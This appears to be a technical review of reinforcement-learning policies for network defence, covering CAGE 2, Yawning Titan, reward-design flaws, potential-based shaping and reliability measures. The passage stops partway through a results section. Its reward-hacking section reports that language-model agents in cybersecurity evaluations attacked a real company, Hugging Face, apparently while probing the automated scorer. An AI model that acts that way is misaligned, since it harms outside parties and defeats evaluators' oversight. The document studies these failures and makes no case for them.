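# Reliability of Reinforcement-Learning Policies in Security: Rewards, Sample Efficiency and Distribution Shift

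## Security tasks as reinforcement-learning problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total over time. The approach became known for playing games, first on Atari consoles and then Go and chess, and researchers have since applied it to computer security. The best-known security task is network defence, in which a program watches a network for intruders and responds to them, for instance by cleaning an infected machine, without waiting for a human analyst. Reinforcement learning has become the main method for this task over the last five years, according to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of one of the field's benchmarks.

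A reinforcement-learning program learns by trial and error, and its early mistakes could damage a working network. Researchers therefore train these programs in simulators called cyber gyms, where a program can fail thousands of times without harming a real network. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with experts inside and outside government and found no such system in operational use. Most of the evidence about these programs therefore comes from simulators. The programs are reliable only if behaviour that scores well in a simulator would also protect a real network against attackers whose actions nobody scripted.

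### One step in a simulated network

CAGE 2 is a simulator from a series of public competitions in automated network defence. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the attacker starts with root access (full administrative control) on one workstation and tries to reach a server that a factory depends on. The defender tries to limit the attacker's presence while keeping the network working.

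At the start of each step, the defender has a 52-bit observation, with four bits for each of 13 hosts. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 security studies, describes the encoding. Two bits show the suspicious activity seen on the host: none, a scan, or an exploit (a break-in through a software flaw). The other two show the attacker's access, as far as the defender knows: none, unknown, ordinary user, or full control. The attacker and defender each choose an action based on the situation before the step. The simulator carries out the attacker's action, then the defender's, and returns a reward and a new observation.

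Kiely and colleagues give the reward as

$$R = -0.1\,(H-1) - V - B - 10\,I$$

where $H$ and $V$ are the numbers of ordinary hosts and of servers on which the attacker has root access, $B$ is 1 if the defender restored a machine on this step, and $I$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the factory's server. The formula subtracts one from $H$ because the defender can never dislodge the attacker from its starting workstation. A perfect score is zero.

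Suppose the attacker has root access on its starting workstation, one other workstation and one server. If the defender only monitors, the reward is −0.1 − 1 = −1.1. If it chooses Restore, which returns the server to a clean state, the server penalty disappears but the action has its own penalty of 1, so the reward is also −1.1. If the defender monitors on the next step, the reward is another −1.1 without the restore but only −0.1 after it, because the attacker normally has to exploit the server and then escalate its privileges before the server penalty returns. An attacker left in place can also move on towards the factory's server, where each successful disruption carries a penalty of 10. The defender therefore has to learn the value of Restore from sums of rewards over many steps.

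### The formal model

The standard model of a problem like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, write it as a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, where a state holds every fact about the network that bears on what happens next.
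- $A$ is the set of actions open to the defender.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$ is the set of possible rewards.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing.

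A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, which comes either after a fixed number of steps (30, 50 or 100 in the CAGE 2 competition) or when some condition holds, such as a win for the attacker. The discounted return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

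with zeros after the episode ends, and an optimal policy is one that makes the expected return as large as possible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value McFadden and colleagues used in their own network-defence experiments, monitoring twice in the example above gives −1.1 + 0.99 × (−1.1) ≈ −2.19 over two steps. Restoring and then monitoring gives −1.1 + 0.99 × (−0.1) ≈ −1.20. Set $\gamma$ to 0 and the tie comes back. At 0.99 a penalty 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value.

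No defender of a real network sees the whole state. For example, an attacker may hold a stolen password that no sensor has registered. The partially observable version of the model, the POMDP, adds a set of observations $\Omega$ and a function $O(o \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each observation. Different states can produce the same observation, and a policy that uses only the latest observation will treat them alike. McFadden and colleagues write that the defender can instead maintain a probability estimate over the hidden states or use a neural network with memory. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) builds a formal model of CAGE 2 from its source code and proves it equivalent to a POMDP. Each host in the model is unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised or under root control.

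The model also has the attacker and defender take turns, which fits less well because real attackers do not wait for the defender to finish. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* that network defence, unlike chess, also has no position in which the defender has definitely won.

### The attacker as part of the environment

In this framing the environment is everything except the defender. Hicks and colleagues list the hosts, the ordinary users and the attacker. That sounds like bookkeeping, but it has a consequence that a little algebra makes plain. Let the attacker choose action $b$ with probability $\pi_A(b \mid s)$ and the users choose $u$ with probability $\pi_U(u \mid s)$, and let $T(s' \mid s, a, b, u)$ stand for the mechanics of the network itself. The transition function that the defender faces is then

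$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b}\sum_{u} \pi_A(b \mid s)\,\pi_U(u \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s, a, b, u).$$

Replacing one attacker with another leaves $T$ unchanged, since every firewall and exploit works as before, but it changes $P$, so the defender faces a different MDP. A policy that was optimal under the old $P$ may do poorly under the new one. A change in ordinary users' habits has the same effect. The state $s$ must also include whatever the attacker remembers, or the Markov assumption fails. An attacker who studies the defender and adapts is even harder to model as part of an MDP, because $P$ then changes while the defender is operating.

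CAGE 2 has two active attackers, both of which follow fixed rules. B-line has some prior knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the factory's server. Meander knows nothing of the layout and tries to gain root access on every host in one part of the network before moving to the next. Kiely and colleagues tested each competition entry against both attackers, for 1,000 episodes at each episode length. Over 100 steps, an entry that combined several learned policies in an ensemble averaged a return of about −11.4 against B-line and −19.4 against Meander. Another entry, with a hierarchy of policies and some hand-written rules, averaged about −13.8 and −16.6, so which entry defends better depends on the attacker. Some hierarchical entries used a selector to identify the attacker and hand control to a policy trained against it.

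### Yawning Titan, CAGE 2 and MiniCAGE

Two simulators account for most of the experiments on reliability. Both are simulated networks, which *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) describes as code that moves between defined states and distinguishes from emulated networks, which consist of virtual machines.

Yawning Titan is the more abstract. Andrew, Spillard and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation*, introduced it as a tool from the UK government for trying out new methods quickly. A network is a graph in which nodes are hosts and edges are connections. Each node has a vulnerability score, a flag for isolation from the network, and two records of compromise, one true and one as the defender sees it. The defender can scan for intrusions, make a node less vulnerable, remove the attacker from it, reset it,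 isolate or reconnect it, or plant a decoy. Unless the attacker has a guaranteed attack, an attacker of skill $q$ takes a node of vulnerability $v$ when the score

$$\frac{100\,q^2}{q + (1 - v)}$$

is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 100. An attacker of skill 0.5 therefore succeeds 25% of the time against a node of vulnerability 0.5, and half the time against a node of vulnerability 1. Operating systems, passwords and protocols do not appear, and there is only one type of node, a feature that the comparison of simulators in *The MAL Simulator* (2026) picks out. Andrew and colleagues left the detail out on purpose, and concede that some would count this against the simulator.

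CAGE 2 has 13 hosts in three subnets, which are sections of the network separated by firewalls: five user machines, three enterprise servers together with the defender's own machine, and an operational subnet of three hosts and the server the factory needs. Hosts differ in their operating systems, open ports and services, so a given exploit or decoy works only on some of them. The defender has 145 actions (*Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response*, 2024). Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, need no target, and eleven more apply to each of the 13 hosts, giving 2 + 13 × 11. The eleven are Analyse (which inspects one host closely), Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy. Remove works only while the attacker lacks root access. Restore works either way but disrupts the host's service.

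CybORG, the software underneath CAGE 2, was slow and contained bugs. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found that CybORG misidentified one decoy as another, that only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host, and that some break-ins never appeared in the defender's observations. They published a corrected version and MiniCAGE, a lightweight reimplementation that ran about 950 times faster with 100 copies in parallel on one processor. To check that MiniCAGE behaves like the original, they ran six pairings of scripted defender and attacker in both for 500 episodes each, and the total rewards matched with a correlation of 1.00. This is good evidence for scripted defenders but weaker evidence for learned ones, which may encounter situations that no script reaches.

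The sizes of MiniCAGE's observation and action spaces also differ between papers. Bates and colleagues describe a 52-bit observation and 145 actions, the same as in CAGE 2. McFadden and colleagues list 78 observed values and 53 actions. This fits the account of Emerson and colleagues, who merged the decoys into one action per host and added scan and decoy information to the observation. Scores from two MiniCAGE studies may therefore come from different versions of the task.

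### The two learning algorithms

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between running the current policy to gather experience and adjusting it to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable. PPO keeps each adjustment small through clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability further in the favoured direction once it has changed by more than a set fraction, typically 20%.

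*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the return that will follow each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. The DQN stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it, so each step can be used in many updates.

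PPO is more common in network defence. Hammar and colleagues counted more than 30 methods tried on CAGE 2 by 2024 and found that the leading ones used PPO.

### Other uses in security

Of the 66 studies from 2018 to 2025 that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, only seven concern network defence. Fifteen train a policy to disguise malicious files or traffic so that a detector misses them, and another fifteen detect intrusions. Ten deal with web security and fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to trigger faults). Six automate penetration testing, the authorised search for ways to break into a system, and four detect malware. Four more concern industrial and other physical systems, including attacks on power grids, and the remaining five cover blockchains and hardware. The review excludes work with multiple learning agents and work without neural networks, so these counts cover only part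 of the literature.

These tasks all have the same formal parts, but the contents of those parts differ greatly. McFadden and colleagues ran experiments with AutoRobust, which rewrites a report of a malware sample's behaviour until a detector classifies it as harmless, and with Link, which builds inputs that make a web page run an attacker's script.

| | CAGE 2 | AutoRobust | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
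| Observation | 52 bits on 13 hosts | 768 numbers that summarise the report | 47 integers on the input and the page's response |
| Actions | 145 | Add or edit an entry, in one of 13 categories, by one of 4 methods | 39 changes to the input |
| Reward | Penalties for compromise, disruption and restores | Fall in the detector's estimate that the sample is malware; one variant adds a bonus for success | Bonus for a working attack, larger the sooner it comes; −1 per step |
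| End of episode | Fixed number of steps | Estimate below 50%, or 1,000 steps | A working attack, or the step limit |

AutoRobust succeeds when the detector changes its verdict, and Link succeeds when the script runs. Network defence has no such clear moment of success. The defender is scored only by a running total of penalties, and someone had to decide how large each penalty should be.

### Where reliability can be lost

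That decision about the reward can cause a policy to fail. In CAGE 2, restoring a host carries the same penalty as one step with a compromised server, so a policy will treat the two as equally bad whether or not any network owner would.

Bates and colleagues trained each of their MiniCAGE policies for 2.5 million steps in 100-step episodes, or 25,000 simulated attacks, far more than a policy could practice against on any real network.

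The attacks have to come from a simulator, so training fits the policy to the simulator's transition function, including its mistakes. Hicks and colleagues attribute the resulting sim-to-real gap partly to how developers simulate the network and partly to how they formulate the task.

Even a faithful simulator describes one network, with one set of users and attackers, at one time. After that, conditions shift.

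Hicks and colleagues think the hard part of network defence is stating the problem correctly, and that algorithms such as PPO and DQN are not the main bottleneck. They build these environments, but they offer no measurement to support this judgement. It is still worth taking seriously, because longer training can help a policy that has learned too little but cannot correct a bad reward or a faulty simulator. Longer training may even make matters worse, since a policy that has been through 25,000 attacks has had that many chances to find a loophole.

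## How a reward can misstate the security goal

Network owners want to keep attackers out and keep services running, but these aims conflict whenever cleaning a machine means taking it offline. Because the reward is a single number, its designer has to put break-ins, repairs and outages on one scale, and training will favour whatever that scale penalises least.

### Weights as exchange rates

Most defence rewards are weighted sums. If $x_i$ counts how often event $i$ happened on a step and $w_i$ is its weight, the reward is

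$$r = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

Hicks and colleagues give a typical set of weights: −2 for a compromised host, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for making no intervention. With these weights, one step with a compromised host counts as much against the policy as two restores, whether the host is a receptionist's laptop or the payroll server. The owner might accept an hour of lost service in exchange for a day without an intruder, but the policy learns only from the ratio between the weights.

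The default reward in Yawning Titan has more terms. Bates and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, list the main ones:

| Action or state | Reward |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| Scan the network, or reconnect a node | 0 |
| Reduce a node's vulnerability, or make it safe | −0.5 |
| Restore a node | −1 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 |
| Isolate a node | −10 |
| A node's vulnerability falls | +4 × the fall |
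| More than 30% of nodes compromised | −1 per compromised node |

Researchers who examined one reward function for network defence called its values arbitrary and found no clear justification for their sizes. The penalty for isolating a node is ten times the penalty for restoring one. In a network of 50 nodes, the defender receives no penalty when an attacker holds 15 nodes, but a penalty of 16 on every step when the attacker holds 16. Below 16 nodes, a defender that does nothing receives a reward of 0.5 per step. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this jump, though other terms in the full function may soften it.

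In CAGE 2, restoring a machine carries the same penalty as leaving a user machine compromised for ten steps. Bates and colleagues point out other odd equivalences. Root access on the factory's server carries the same penalty as root access on an enterprise server, although an attacker on the factory's server is much closer to causing a disruption, which carries a penalty of 10. A compromised ordinary host next to the factory's server carries the same 0.1 penalty as a compromised user machine at the far end of the network.

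These rates seem to affect what policies do. The policies that Bates and colleagues trained on the default reward restored a host on about 86 of the 100 steps in an episode. About 57 of those restores went to enterprise hosts and only 16 to user machines, even though the attacker has to pass through the user machines first. The attacker often held an enterprise host but almost never disrupted the factory's server. The researchers suggest that the best way to protect the server under this reward may be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck there. They consider this strategy untenable on a real network.

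Poor learning may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the 2026 policies' constant restoring. Those policies lost about 99 points an episode, mostly through their own restores. The competition's winning method, which Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained on a corrected version of CAGE 2 in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, lost only about 16 against the same attacker. A hand-written rule for choosing decoys helped that method, but the 2026 policies were still far from the best possible score.

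The 2023 study also changed the weights directly. It trained the winning method 15 times on each version of the reward and scored every policy on the original one. Multiplying the two larger penalties by ten and leaving the smallest alone lowered the average return over 100 steps against Meander, the attacker that explores the whole network, from −17.0 to −42.2. Dividing every penalty by ten, which keeps the ratios between them the same, lowered it about as much, to −43.7. Neither change made a significant difference against B-line. Because the absolute size of a reward affects how well PPO learns, this experiment cannot isolate the effect of the ratios.

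A simulated step also has no fixed length in real time. Hicks and colleagues note that the standard model treats all steps as equally long, while a scan or restore on a real network may take seconds, minutes or longer. The CAGE 2 weights make one restore worth one step of attacker control over a server, which could be a minute or an hour depending on what a step represents.

The problem also arises outside network defence. Suppose an intrusion detector earns +1 for each attack it flags and loses $f$ for each false alarm. Flagging an event increases the detector's expected reward if the probability of an attack exceeds $f/(1+f)$, which is 50% for $f = 1$ and 90% for $f = 9$. McFadden and colleagues warn that a reward function described only as rewarding detection and penalising false positives can produce vastly different behaviour, depending on the relative sizes of the reward and penalty.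 Ten of the 66 papers they reviewed left the reward function unclear, so readers could not calculate such a threshold.

### When a restore costs too much

A small example shows how changing a single reward weight can reverse a policy. An attacker breaks into a host with probability 0.9 on each step that begins with the host clean. The defender sees the break-in and may restore the host before the simulator calculates the penalty. The reward is −2 if the host is still compromised, +0.1 if the defender did not intervene, and $-c$ for a restore.

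A defender that restores after every break-in pays $c$ on nine steps in ten and collects 0.1 on the tenth:

$$0.9 \times (-c) + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.9c + 0.01 \text{ per step.}$$

A defender that never restores soon loses the host permanently and then receives $-2 + 0.1 = -1.9$ per step. The two rewards are equal at $c = 1.91/0.9 \approx 2.12$.

| Restore cost $c$ | Always restore | Never restore | Best-scoring defender |
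|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.89 | −1.90 | Restores every time |
| 2 | −1.79 | −1.90 | Restores every time |
| 2.2 | −1.97 | −1.90 | Leaves the host to the attacker |
| 3 | −2.69 | −1.90 | Leaves the host to the attacker |

Raising $c$ from 2 to 2.2 lowers the best possible score by only 0.11 per step, but the attacker goes from never holding the host at the end of a step to holding it permanently. Someone who looked only at average scores would hardly notice this change. Discounting does not remove the problem, since the threshold is still 2.12 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

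The threshold also depends on the attacker. If the attacker breaks in with probability $p$, the penalty for a compromised host is $k$ and the bonus for not intervening is $b$, restoring is worthwhile as long as

$$c < \frac{k}{p} - b.$$

With $p = 0.1$ the limit rises to 19.9. So at $c = 5$ the best-scoring defender keeps restoring the host against an occasional attacker, but not against one who breaks in on more than about 39% of steps. A designer who chose $c = 5$ to discourage needless restores would have unintentionally rewarded the defender for leaving the host unrestored against the most persistent attackers.

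Giving up the host can be reasonable if restoring it would stop a production line, since the owner might prefer to tolerate the intruder for a while. The owner should then set $c$ from the cost of the stoppage, but the designers of these simulators mostly chose round numbers.

In the same example, the defender that always restores is never penalized for compromise, although the attacker gets in on nine steps out of ten. Bates and colleagues found that cyber gyms generally have this gap, because a break-in that starts and ends within one step appears in neither the reward nor the defender's observation. An attacker on a real network could use that time to copy a password.

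### Missing costs, repair bonuses and simulator flaws

Adjusting a reward's weights cannot make up for a missing term. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a defender that locks every account, which keeps out anyone with a stolen password but also locks out all the staff. If the reward has no term for staff who cannot work, the defender scores very well, and the high score makes the error hard to notice.

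CAGE 2's reward formula has gaps of this kind. It penalizes restoring a host but not removing an attacker's session or setting up a decoy. It doesn't penalize the defender for an attacker with ordinary user access until the attacker gains root access, and it never penalizes stolen data. In one Yawning Titan setting, Bates and colleagues trained policies on a reward with no penalty for restoring nodes, and the policies restored a node on all 100 steps. That was the right answer in a simulator where attacks came on 90% of steps and never failed, but it would be intolerable on a network that people use. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulating ordinary users realistically, since a policy trained without them may defend well but badly disrupt normal traffic. The reward then also needs a term for that disruption.

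Another error is to reward repairs. Suppose a defender earns +1 whenever it cleans an infected host. It earns nothing if it prevents every break-in, but if it allows break-ins and cleans up after each one, it can earn +1 every two steps, or 50 over a 100-step episode. A penalty of 0.5 for each step with an infected host would reduce this total but leave it positive. Yawning Titan's bonus for reducing vulnerability has the same structure, because the terms listed above include no matching penalty when vulnerability rises. A policy could exploit this only if something in the chosen configuration raises vulnerability again.

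This is reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward through behaviour that does not serve the goal. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Clear cases in network defence are harder to find. In the 2023 study, Bates and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 or 1.0 for every CAGE 2 step that would otherwise have a reward of zero, and looked for signs that the defender was gaming it, for instance by not scanning hosts that might be infected. They concluded that it was not, and scores on the original reward stayed close to the baseline against both attackers. This is reassuring about bonuses for a clean network, but the study did not test bonuses for repairs, which give the defender a reason to let hosts become infected. Judging policies by the original reward would also miss any harm that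 reward leaves out.

A policy can also benefit from mistakes in the simulator. The CAGE 2 competition ran on software in which one exploit always failed on two of the user machines, and the defender's first observation wrongly showed that the attacker had scanned every host. After the organisers fixed both bugs, the 2023 team could not reproduce the winner's score against B-line. They got −16.0 over 100 steps, compared with −13.8 in the competition, but training on the old version reproduced the original score. This does not establish that the winner exploited the bugs, because an exploit that never works makes the task easier for any defender. The team retrained the method after the fix, so the lower score may just reflect a harder task. They also suspect that some policies in the first CAGE competition used unorthodox strategies that relied on bugs, but they did not test this.

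Nobody seems to have counted how often security rewards fail in these ways. McFadden and colleagues judged that 23 of the 66 papers they reviewed modelled the security task at least partly incorrectly, but most of those errors concerned states and transitions. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They advise researchers to examine which hosts the attacker reached and how the defender responded.

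Language-model agents, which have far more freedom than a policy in a cyber gym, have shown related behaviour. In July 2026, agents in internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

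This happened in an evaluation, so it is not an example of a policy finding a loophole during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an earlier training run had reinforced cheating, which the company thinks may have contributed. Only OpenAI's account supports this link, because METR did not investigate the earlier incidents in training. The incident does show that agents can go well outside their assigned task in pursuit of a score, even when this does not improve their results, as OpenAI reports was the case here. It is weak evidence about a CAGE 2 defender, which can only choose from a fixed list of actions.

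### Potential-based shaping

Designers add many of these extra terms as hints, a practice called reward shaping. A policy may need many steps to contain an attack, and a small bonus along the way gives the learning algorithm an earlier sign of progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe to add.

The designer first chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, that rates how good each state is. On every move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the defender then receives an additional reward of

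$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Moving to a better state brings a bonus, and falling back brings a charge. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted hints add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because the step that reaches $s_t$ adds $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ and the step that leaves it subtracts the same amount. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the defender does not control the starting state. The hints therefore shift the expected return of every policy by the same amount and do not change which policy is best.

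*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee in finite episodes requires the potential to be zero at the end. Otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains and favours policies that finish in a high-potential state. The basic guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this condition explicit in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

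The repair loop makes a good test. Let the potential be 0 when the host is clean and −1 when it is infected, with $\gamma = 0.99$. An infection then brings a hint of −0.99 and a repair brings +1. Seen from the start of the cycle, the repair comes one step later and is worth $0.99 \times 1$, so the total is

$$-0.99 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0,$$

which is exactly what the defender gets for keeping the host clean. Waiting before the repair does not help. Each step with the host still infected brings +0.01, but the delay reduces the value of the repair by the same amount. A flat bonus of +1 for repairs, by contrast, would leave a profit of 0.99 on the first cycle. The cancellation works only if the $\gamma$ in the hint is the same as the one the algorithm uses to discount rewards.

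This also suggests a way to fix the vulnerability bonus in Yawning Titan. If the potential were −4 times the network's total vulnerability, the defender would still gain about four times any fall in vulnerability, but it would also lose about four times any rise.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term, apart from one that rescales the whole reward, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the MDP. They traced some well-known bugs in earlier shaping attempts to hints of these other kinds.

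The theorem guarantees that adding a potential preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, so it also preserves the effects of any mistakes in that reward. In the restore example with $c = 3$, the best-scoring defender abandons the host whatever potential the designer adds. The guarantee also doesn't cover every term in a typical defence reward. A penalty for restoring a host depends on the action taken and does not cancel later, so it changes what the policy is optimising. Designers would have to decide which terms belong to the goal and which are only hints, and the weighted sums in current simulators mix the two. Hints that preserve the optimal policy can still fail to speed up learning, because according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the speed of learning depends on how the designer defines the potential.

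### Shaping when the defender cannot see the state

In the repair example, computing the potential requires knowing whether the host is infected, which the defender often does not know. A simulator has the true state, so it can supply the right hints during training, and the sum cancels as before. But two situations that look identical to the defender may then produce different hints, which makes learning noisier. A real network could not supply these hints, so they would be unavailable for further training after deployment.

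The designer could compute the potential from what the defender has observed. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states, and the same cancellation holds for a history of observations. But such a potential can penalise the defender for discovering an infection. Suppose the potential is −1 for each host that the defender has found to be infected. When the defender analyses a host and discovers a hidden infection, it immediately receives −0.99, while a defender that never analyses hosts receives nothing. Repairing the host later makes up the loss, but a policy early in training may not yet have learned to do this, and could learn to stop analysing hosts.

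A third option is to define the potential on the defender's belief, the probability it assigns to each possible state. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022), which concerns how a searcher should trace a smell to its source, includes a proof that such a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The ideal potential would resemble the optimal value function, which gives the expected return from each belief under the best policy. The designer has to guess this function because finding it is the purpose of training. Updating the belief correctly also requires a model of the attacker's behavior, and reinforcement learning was attractive in this field partly because it was expected not to need one.

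Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether a suitable potential can be built for network defence, given how little the defender sees. In their experiments, they took the simpler approach of removing most of the hints and rewarding the defender only in a few states, such as when the attacker held no hosts.

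## Experiments comparing sparse and dense rewards

Bates and colleagues (2026) trained several thousand policies on five rewards, three sparse and two dense, and compared them by counting the machines the attacker held.

| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
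| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the factory's server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, −0.5 for a restore, −0.25 for a decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The complex dense reward is a cleaned-up version of those in popular simulators. It omits some of their stranger terms, such as Yawning Titan's 30% threshold, so the comparison is fairly favorable to dense rewards.

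A reward is called sparse here if few states carry it, even if a policy receives it often. For example, a defender that keeps the network clean earns the sparse positive reward on every step. In 2023, Bates and colleagues described CAGE 2's standard reward as sparse because penalties arrive only occasionally. In 2026, they classed the same reward as dense because it combines many terms.

### Counting compromised machines

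The returns of these policies are not useful for ranking them. On a 50-node network, the return for a 100-step episode ranges from 0 to 100 under the sparse positive reward and from −5,000 to 0 under the dense negative one. Rescaling the returns to a common range would not help, because the maximum return can correspond to different levels of compromise under different rewards. In one set of Yawning Titan experiments, the sparse negative policies averaged 0.0, the highest return that reward allows, while the attacker held 9.3 nodes on average. The sparse positive policies also earned their maximum return, 100, while the attacker held 0.9 nodes on average.

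Even under a single reward, the return is a poor measure of how well a policy defends the network. Policies trained with the dense negative reward and without decoys had an average return of −647 when the attacker moved first in each step and −729 when the defender did, although the attacker held about the same number of nodes (3.2 and 3.1). Only a defender that moves second can clean up before the end-of-step count.

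Bates and colleagues therefore count after each move. If $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes partway through step $t$, after the first actor has moved, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at the end, the ground truth score is

$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right).$$

In the paper's example, the attacker holds three nodes partway through a step, and the defender restores one before the step ends. The usual end-of-step count is two, while the ground truth score is max(3, 2) = 3. Lower scores are better, and the study averages them over all steps in an episode.

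The score does not depend on the training reward, so it is a fair way to compare agents trained with different rewards, but it still gives every machine equal value. This is harmless in this version of Yawning Titan, where the nodes are interchangeable, but in MiniCAGE it means that a user's workstation counts as much as the factory's server.

In a later simulator in the CAGE series, the return can badly misrepresent a defender's work. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* reports that penalties for restoring machines account for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two learned policies that researchers use as reference defenders in that simulator. A hand-written rule recovered more machines than KEEP and, by KEEP's own criterion, chose correctly more often (65.2% of cases against 45.6%). It still scored 333 points lower per episode, almost entirely because the simulator deducts points for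 every restore request, including those it discards because the agent is busy.

### Measuring steadiness, repeatability and risk

A policy that usually works can have a good average score even if it occasionally loses control of the network. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed a set of reliability measures and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. The 2026 study adapts three of these measures.

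Dispersion across time (DT) measures how much performance fluctuates during training. It is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of the changes between successive points on the training curve, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, calculated within a sliding window and averaged over windows and runs. Using changes rather than raw performance keeps steady improvement from counting as instability.

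Dispersion across runs (DR) is the interquartile range of performance among separate training runs. A low value means that repeating the training should give a similar result.

Conditional value at risk concerns the finished policy. For a quantity $X$ such as the return of an episode, and a small fraction $\alpha$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right],$$

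where $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the value that $X$ falls below in a fraction $\alpha$ of cases. This averages the lower tail, which is the bad one for returns. For a count of compromised machines the bad tail is the upper one, so the relevant figure is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \ge \text{VaR}_{1-\alpha}(X)\right].$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 test episodes, this is the average over the 50 episodes in which the attacker did best.

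The first two measures are hard to interpret. DT is in units of reward, and a dense reward on 50 nodes covers a range 50 times wider than the sparse positive reward does. Bates and colleagues do not describe any rescaling of the curves, and without it dense rewards would look less steady even if the policies behaved identically. DT is also very low for a policy that has stopped learning, because its reward curve is flat.

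For dispersion across runs, the study averages each run's reward over the last 20% of training to get $R_i$, and then reports

$$DR' = \text{IQR}\left(\frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the runs, as the notation suggests, this normalization cancels the spread between runs that DR′ should measure. Five runs that end at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a DR′ of about 1.41, and so do five runs that end at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A low DR′ then means only that the middle runs are close together relative to the outliers. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the range of performance over the course of training instead.

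### Results in Yawning Titan

The researchers set up Yawning Titan as a line of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. The attacker always enters at the same node, attacks on 90% of steps and never fails. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in a second version it can also place decoys. The researchers used three turn orders: attacker first, defender first, and one they call "random", which alternates between the other two at each step and leaves only the starting order to chance. Under the random order, the attacker sometimes moves twice before the defender can respond.

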